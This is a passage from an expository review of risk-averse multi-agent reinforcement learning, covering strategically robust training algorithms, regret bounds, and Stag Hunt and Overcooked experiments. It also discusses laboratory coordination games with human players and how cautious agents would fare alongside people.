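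When a partner in the work game works 90% of the time, always free-riding earns an average reward of 0.90 and has a risk-adjusted value of 0.75 at τ = 2, so caution can lower average reward by at most 0.15. The cautious agent works about 10% of the time and earns 0.87. This loss of 0.03 is worthwhile only if new partners work less than 60% of the time on average.

The argument also applies to new partners that have finished training. If a designer knew which partners an agent would meet, and how often, ordinary training against that mixture would give the highest possible average reward, and caution could at best match it. Caution raises the average with new partners only when the designer lacks this knowledge and ordinary training has used the wrong mixture.

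### Why the argument fails when both players change

When both players train cautiously, the partner's strategy also moves, from q₀ to q_τ. The change in an agent's payoff then has two parts:

price of caution = U(x_τ, q_τ) − max over x of U(x, q_τ)

partner effect = max over x of U(x, q_τ) − U(x₀, q₀)

An agent's own caution never raises its average reward against a given partner, but its partner's caution can. In the two-robot game at τε = 1, each robot supplies 0.4ā and gets −0.100ā². The best reply to such a partner is to supply only 0.3ā, for a payoff of −0.090ā², so each robot loses 0.010ā² through its own caution. But each also gains 0.021ā² from its partner's extra effort, and ends up 0.011ā² better off than if neither were cautious. In the Stag Hunt, a partner's caution lowers the agent's reward, because the best available payoff falls from 4 to 2 once the partner switches to hares.

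Qu and colleagues call their theorems "free-lunch" results because of gains like the robots', but the name needs two qualifications. If the players share every reward and cost, no pair can beat the best joint policy, so caution can raise the score with the training partner only where ordinary training has produced a worse one. And an agent that meets a new partner whose training is over cannot change how that partner trained, so it gets no partner effect unless the partner's designer also chose caution.

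### An algorithm for larger games

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) study how caution and randomness affect learning in games with too many situations to list. Their algorithm is called RQRE-OVI, where RQRE is their abbreviation for an RQE and OVI stands for optimistic value iteration. It represents each combination of situation and actions with d numbers, called features, and estimates the combination's value as a weighted sum of them.

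Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step to the first:

1. It treats the estimated values at the next step as the payoff table of a one-move game and computes an approximate RQE.
2. It calculates what the next situation is worth to each player under those strategies, including the adjustment for an uncertain partner and the entropy term.
3. It adds this value, adjusted for the risk of an unlucky environment, to the reward that the player actually received.
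4. It fits the weights to these totals by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights.
5. It adds a bonus to combinations it has rarely tried, and caps every estimate at the highest possible value, B.

The agents then play an episode using the RQE of the resulting tables. The optimism applies to gaps in the data, so it encourages exploration without making an agent expect a helpful partner. Unlike SRPO, the algorithm computes both players' strategies together.

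### What the regret bound says about caution

Gonzales and colleagues measure *regret*. In each episode, they take the most that any player could have gained by changing only its own strategy, and they add these amounts over K episodes. Gains count in risk-adjusted value, including the entropy term. Apart from constants and logarithms, total regret is at most

L × B × √(K d³ H³) + K × H × (e₁ + L(e₂ + e₃))

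Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and L limits how much the adjustment for environmental risk can magnify an error. The errors come from estimating environmental risk (e₁), estimating risk from the partner (e₂), and approximating the equilibrium (e₃). Per episode, the square-root term halves whenever K quadruples, but the contribution from the errors does not shrink as K grows.

Randomness loosens the bound by raising B. When each player has A actions and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, B is H(1 + ε log A), where ε is the paper's symbol for the reciprocal of the entropy weight. With six actions, B is 1.18H at ε = 0.1 and 2.79H at ε = 1.

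Greater caution (a higher τ) allows a rougher equilibrium calculation, because the limit on e₃ is proportional to B/√τ, so quadrupling τ halves it. But it also makes environmental risk much harder to estimate from samples, because the entropic measure gives exponentially more weight to rare outcomes. The paper's limit on e₁ is proportional to exp(τB)/τ, which is lowest at τ = 1/B. It rises as τ falls below 1/B because of a loose step in the derivation. Using the exact range of the exponential gives (exp(τB) − 1)/τ, which increases with τ throughout. Raising τ from 1/B to 10/B multiplies this corrected limit by about 1,300.

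The bound is far too loose to predict experimental results. In the paper's Stag Hunt, which has 200 features and 75 steps, the agents trained for 5,000 episodes, but the square-root term falls below the highest possible value only after about 3.4 trillion, even ignoring constants.

Regret also does not measure how much reward agents lose by being cautious. The theorem compares agents with an equilibrium for their own τ, so the standard changes with τ. Two hunters at an equilibrium where they nearly always choose hares have no regret, although they earn about half of what they could. Gonzales and colleagues describe a *Pareto frontier* between expected performance and robustness, a set of choices where improving one requires giving up some of the other. The bound does not specify how much reward is lost at each degree of robustness, so the evidence for that tradeoff has to come from experiments.

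### Smooth policies and their price

The paper's other main theoretical claim is about errors in estimated payoffs. Suppose two players earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A Nash solver that always selects the better equilibrium switches both players from the first action to the second as α passes 1, so an estimation error, however small, can trigger the switch.

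Gonzales and colleagues argue that an RQE instead changes by at most a constant times the change in payoffs. Entropy and caution give each player's objective a rounded peak, so a small change in payoffs moves the peak only slightly. At ε = 1 and τ = 0, for example, raising α from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers the probability of the first action from 50.25% to 49.75%.

The smoothness result needs each player to have one best reply to a given partner and the game to have one equilibrium. The rounded peak guarantees only the first. The paper treats the uniqueness of the equilibrium as automatic, but the work game had three equilibria at ε = 0.2 without caution. In the α game at ε = 0.1, an equilibrium remains near each matching choice until τ reaches about 6, so a solver that picks the better one can still jump between them.

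Above that threshold, with α = 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin. Their policies then vary smoothly with the payoffs, but the players earn an average of 0.5, whereas they would earn almost 1 if they settled on one action.

### Experiments with hunters and cooks

Gonzales and colleagues compared RQRE-OVI with the baselines QRE-OVI, which keeps the entropy term but is risk-neutral, and NQ-OVI, which computes a Nash equilibrium at every step. Their theory defines τ as above, with higher values meaning more caution, but they treat lower values as more cautious when discussing the experiments. The results fit the second reading, because agents with the lowest τ behave least like the risk-neutral baseline. The code probably multiplies the KL penalty by τ instead of dividing by it.

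In the Stag Hunt game, two agents move around a 9×9 grid for 75 steps, pick up a stag or a hare, and meet to collect the usual payoffs of 4, 2 or 0. Hares lie beside the starting points and stags in the corners. After each meeting the agents start again, so they can score several times in an episode. In Overcooked, two agents share a cramped kitchen for 100 steps. Each soup needs three onions and earns 20 when delivered, with smaller rewards for intermediate tasks.

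The table shows self-play in the Stag Hunt and one robustness test in Overcooked, where the partner ignored its policy 30% of the time and instead took a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction. "Cautious" means a printed τ of 0.05 or less in the Stag Hunt and a moderate setting in Overcooked.

| Measure | Cautious | Less cautious | QRE-OVI | NQ-OVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, team return | near 20 | near 60 | in between | in between |
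| Overcooked, share of return kept | 60–80% | below 40% | below 40% | below 40% |

The cautious hunters gave up two thirds of the team return, and their choice of prey explains only part of the loss. A mutual stag hunt is worth 8 to the team and a mutual hare hunt 4, so the returns correspond to about 7.5 stag hunts per episode for the stag hunters and 5 hare hunts for the cautious agents. The cautious agents earned half as much per hunt and also hunted together less often, even though hares were closer.

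The cautious agents kept nearly all of their return when the partner misbehaved, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But measuring return as a percentage of each agent's own starting score favors agents that start low. A cautious team that keeps all of its 20 points outscores a team that started at 60 only if that team loses more than two thirds of its points.

In Overcooked, caution had little effect on self-play returns, which were similar for all the RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI agents. NQ-OVI did notably worse according to the paper's text, but its returns were similar or slightly lower according to a caption. If the text is right, caution cannot explain RQRE-OVI's advantage over NQ-OVI, because QRE-OVI did just as well as RQRE-OVI without it.

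Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents trained by different algorithms. In nearly every pairing, the RQRE-OVI agent earned at least as much as its partner, and moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as NQ-OVI partners. Both agents receive the same 20 points for a delivery, so the cautious agents must have earned more by doing more of the tasks with smaller rewards, such as putting an onion in the pot (3 points) or picking up a soup (8 points). This fits the theory that caution reduces free-riding, but the pairs may not have delivered more soup. To test that directly, researchers could pair each type of agent with the same set of partners and compare the team scores.

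The number of training runs is also unclear. A caption mentions five seeds, but the appendix says all the Stag Hunt experiments used one. The paper averages results over 200 test episodes, which reduces the effect of chance within episodes but not the effect of chance in training.

### Choosing τ before the partners are known

A designer can use the adversary's formula to choose a starting value for τ. If a partner's failure lowers the agent's payoff by Δ, the adversary multiplies the odds of failure by exp(τΔ). Suppose the partner fails 1% of the time in training, and the designer wants the agent to be ready for one who fails 10% of the time. The odds must rise elevenfold, so τ should be log(11)/Δ, or about 2.4/Δ. This makes τ about 2.4 if a failure loses 1 point, and 0.12 if it loses a soup worth 20 points. This is only a first guess, because in a long task the adversary can interfere at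 many steps.

The designer can choose τ better with a validation set of partners kept out of training. The designer trains several agents at each τ, pairs them with every validation partner, and compares their average and worst scores. The number of different partners matters more than the number of episodes with each. Suppose 60% of new partners in the Stag Hunt hunt stags and the rest hunt hares, so always hunting stags is best on average. A random sample of ten partners has a majority of hare hunters about one time in six, which would lead the designer to choose too much caution. With 50 partners, the chance of such a majority is about 6%.

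Trying many values of τ also inflates the validation score of the best one, since some of its lead will be luck. Testing that value with a second set of unused partners gives a fairer estimate. Neither set shows how the agent will perform with a kind of partner missing from both.

If τ is too high, agents approach their security strategies, and the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores can close even as both scores fall. A designer who chose τ to minimise that gap, or to maximise the share of reward agents keep with a disturbed partner, could end up with agents that consistently earn very little reward.

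### When only one partner is cautious

Gonzales and colleagues gave both players the same τ in every experiment and left unequal values for future research. The work game shows why unequal values matter. The table again uses ε = 0.2, with τ = 10 for cautious agents.

| Agents trained together | Rewards | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 0.55 and 0.83 | 1.38 |
| One cautious, one risk-neutral | 0.57 and 0.88 | 1.44 |
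| Both cautious | 0.64 and 0.64 | 1.28 |

When only one agent is cautious, the game has a single equilibrium, in which that agent works 93% of the time and its partner 16%. Joint welfare is higher than in either of the other pairs, but the cautious agent's average reward is only 0.57. Without caution, it would have had an even chance of becoming the free-rider and would have averaged 0.69.

Because the roles are the same in every run, a cautious agent from one run and a risk-neutral agent from another also reach 1.44. The arrangement depends on pairing one agent of each kind. Two cautious agents get 0.62 each, and two risk-neutral agents get 0.23 because both have learned to rely on a worker.

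In the Stag Hunt, one player's caution harms both. If one hunter always chooses hares, the other learns to do the same, and joint welfare falls from 8 to 4, as it would if both were cautious.

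## What laboratory games with people show

Many of an agent's new partners will be people. Human behaviour also helped inspire the objective. Mazumdar and colleagues combined risk aversion with bounded rationality partly because experiments had found both in human players. Even if the objective describes people well, agents trained with it may not work well with them. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns how people play, not how well they work with cautious agents.

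### A safe choice and a risky one

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, designed a version in which each player has a safe action and a risky one. The table shows the payoffs in cents, with the row player's first.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
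|---|---|---|
| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Sixty-eight students each played ten rounds of a game against randomly changing opponents. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, row players choose Up 53% of the time and column players choose Right 53% of the time. In the experiment, row players chose Up 47% of the time, but column players chose Right only 35%.

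Random mistakes cannot explain this result if players are risk-neutral and choose the better option more often than the worse one. Suppose column players chose Right less than half the time. Up would then pay row players less than Down on average, so they would choose Up less than half the time. That would make Right pay column players more than Left, so they would choose Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. In the experiment, column players favoured Left in all six sessions. If each session had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

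Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion by valuing a payoff of x cents at x^(1−r), where r is 0 for a risk-neutral player. The best fit was r = 0.44. At that value, an even chance of 370 or 10 cents is worth the same as a certain 134 cents, although its average payoff is 190 cents. The model's log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed choices more probable, was −455.8. No risk-neutral model of this kind can score higher than about −471, which is roughly the score of a model that assumes everyone chooses by tossing a coin.

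That is a large improvement, but the model has two adjustable values (r and the rate of mistakes) and this game has only two frequencies to match. The results from other games are more convincing. The same method gave r = 0.42 for three games that Ochs ran in 1995, and 0.43 for four games that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber studied in 2000. In those four games, one pair of values came close to matching eight frequencies. But the estimated rate of mistakes varied widely between the studies, so the complete model does not carry over from one study to another.

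These results support ordinary risk aversion, a dislike of variable payoffs whatever their source. To test it separately, Goeree and colleagues had the students choose between lotteries with the same payoffs as the game. Those choices gave r = 0.31, compared with 0.44 in the game. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so there is little evidence that the students were more averse to risk from an opponent than from a random draw.

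Strategic risk aversion can explain the students' choices equally well. With payoffs in dollars, the objective of Qu and colleagues reproduces both observed frequencies if τ and ε are both about 0.33 for every player. Column players then act as if their opponents chose Up 59% of the time instead of 47%, and row players act as if theirs chose Right 52% instead of 35%. This explanation also uses two adjustable values to match two frequencies, so the game cannot show which kind of caution the students had.

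### Four parameters for two frequencies

Mazumdar and colleagues took this game and twelve others from a 2008 study by Selten and Chmura. For each game, they looked for an RQE that matched people's average strategy, and they report matches to within 1%.

Each player has its own τ and ε, so each game has four adjustable values, again to fit only two frequencies. A close match is therefore weak evidence that people play an RQE. Mazumdar and colleagues wanted to show only that some of the settings for which an RQE is easy to compute produce humanlike play. The 1% figure also needs some caution, because they report that the strategies their algorithm learned varied by about 2% over some 20 runs.

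The fits also used the two combinations of penalty and randomness term that the theorem on easy computation covers, but SRPO uses a different combination. A stronger test of any of these versions would estimate τ and ε from some of the games and use them to predict play in the rest.

### One low contributor in a group of fifteen

Players in matching pennies have opposed interests, so these games reveal little about cooperation. The classic experiment on that subject is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the game and the outcome. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

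0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As in the Stag Hunt, effort was useful only if the others matched it. After each round, the players usually learned only the group's lowest effort.

| Group | Deduction per unit of effort | What happened |
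|---|---|---|
| 14–16 players | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same players | None | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
| Same players | $0.10 again | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

The second row suggests that the players understood the game, since they chose the highest effort when it was free. In large groups, they were discouraged by the chance that one person would do less. Raising one's effort by a level always costs $0.10 and brings in $0.20 only if everyone else chooses that level or higher, so it is worthwhile on average only if the chance that they all do is at least half.

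Suppose the other players choose at random from the seven levels. In a pair, the partner chooses at least 4 with probability 57% and at least 5 with probability 43%, so the best effort is 4. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose at least 2 is only 12%, so the best effort is 1. Once players start to respond this way, low efforts become more common, which further weakens the case for a high effort.

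A risk-neutral player would reason the same way, so the collapse is not evidence of risk aversion, though risk aversion would add to it. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. In a group of 15, a risk-neutral player should choose 7 only if each of the others does so at least 95% of the time. For a risk-averse player with τ = 2 and payoffs in dollars, the threshold is 98%. In a pair, the threshold rises from 50% to 77%. Risk aversion therefore changes little in a large group, where cooperation was already unlikely, and much more in a pair, where people often cooperate.

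A related experiment supports this explanation. When payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, one low contributor could do little harm. Groups of nine settled near their first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort level.

An artificial agent with a very high τ would choose an effort of 1 in any group. Most people in large groups end up doing the same. But if the agent were paired with one person, it would prevent the cooperation that most fixed pairs achieved, and a person who chose 7 would earn $0.10. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs chose partly to influence what their partner would do later, which cannot work with an agent that always chooses 1.

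### Putting a price on uncertainty about others

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) measured in money how much people feared relying on one another, which the minimum-effort game does not show. Each participant chose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum, from €1.50 to €15, and a gamble that paid €15 or nothing. In one set of choices, the gamble was a lottery with a two-thirds chance of winning. In the others, it paid only if enough members of the participant's group also chose it. Participants learned no results until the end, so they could not adjust to one another.

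The table shows the highest certain sum that participants in Frankfurt turned down, on average, for each gamble.

| The gamble pays if | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A die roll succeeds (two-thirds chance) | €7.60 | €7.50 |
| A third of the others join | €9.30 | €9.40 |
| Two thirds of the others join | €6.60 | €6.50 |
| All the others join | €4.90 | €4.00 |

People who were wary of the lottery also tended to be wary of relying on others. In Frankfurt, each additional lottery choice a participant made was associated with about 0.5 more choices to rely on the group. This suggests that the two kinds of caution overlap, but the common-resource experiment by Spencer and colleagues suggests that they can differ.

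Heinemann and colleagues then used each person's lottery choices to estimate how likely that person thought the group was to succeed. Most people underestimated the chance when only a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two thirds or all of them had to. Strategic risk aversion implies pessimism in both cases. People also responded little to group size when the required share stayed the same, although size greatly affected the chance of success when everyone had to join. Even with only €1.50 to give up, a group of four drawn at random from the Frankfurt participants would succeed 37% of the time, and a group of ten only 2%.

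The estimates could reflect a low expectation of success, *ambiguity aversion* (a dislike of not knowing the probabilities), or both. Heinemann and colleagues cite 1994 experiments in which Camerer and Karjalainen found only slight ambiguity aversion in strategic games. If that holds more widely, the reduction in free-riding that Eichberger and Kelsey predicted for public goods may also be small among people.

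An agent that plays its security strategy always takes the certain sum in these games, and the measurements also show when that is a mistake. Suppose the agent joins three people from Frankfurt and can either take €7.50 or choose a gamble that succeeds if at least one of them chooses it too. The gamble would succeed at least 98% of the time, so by taking the €7.50 the agent would give up about half of what it could earn. With nine people who must all join, the gamble would succeed only about 3% of the time, and even a certain €1.50 would be the better choice.

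It also matters which people the agent meets. When five of seven people had to give up €7.50, the estimated chance of success was 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona. The Barcelona sample had only 28 people and may be unusual, but a τ chosen for one of these groups could work poorly for another.

### Describing people and working with them

An agent should choose a good reply to what people do, so even if people were strategically risk-averse, caution might not be the agent's best strategy. For example, when efforts are substitutes and cautious people do more of the work, the agent's best reply is to do less. An accurate model of human caution would therefore be most useful as a training partner for the agent.

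The reasons for making an agent cautious are instead that the designer doesn't know which people it will meet, and that those people can gain from its caution. In the work game, cautious agents (τ = 10, ε = 0.2) work 79% of the time. A person who recognises this can idle and earn an average of 0.79. Risk-neutral agents come in two types, which work 88% and 20% of the time. A person who can tell them apart can idle with the first type and work with the second, earning an average of 0.74. A person who can't should always work, which earns 0.60. The agent's caution therefore benefits the person, although it leaves most of the work to the agent. This is a good result if the agent is a machine whose effort matters little. In the minimum-effort game, however, the same caution would hurt anyone who tried to cooperate.

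Qu and colleagues tested SRPO only with artificial partners and list collaboration between people and AI as future work. A direct test would pair the same people with both IPPO and SRPO agents, without telling them which was which, in one game where efforts are substitutes and another where they are complements. It would need to record each person's payoff and effort as well as the team score, because people may slack off beside an agent that does most of the work, or give up on one that never risks relying on them.
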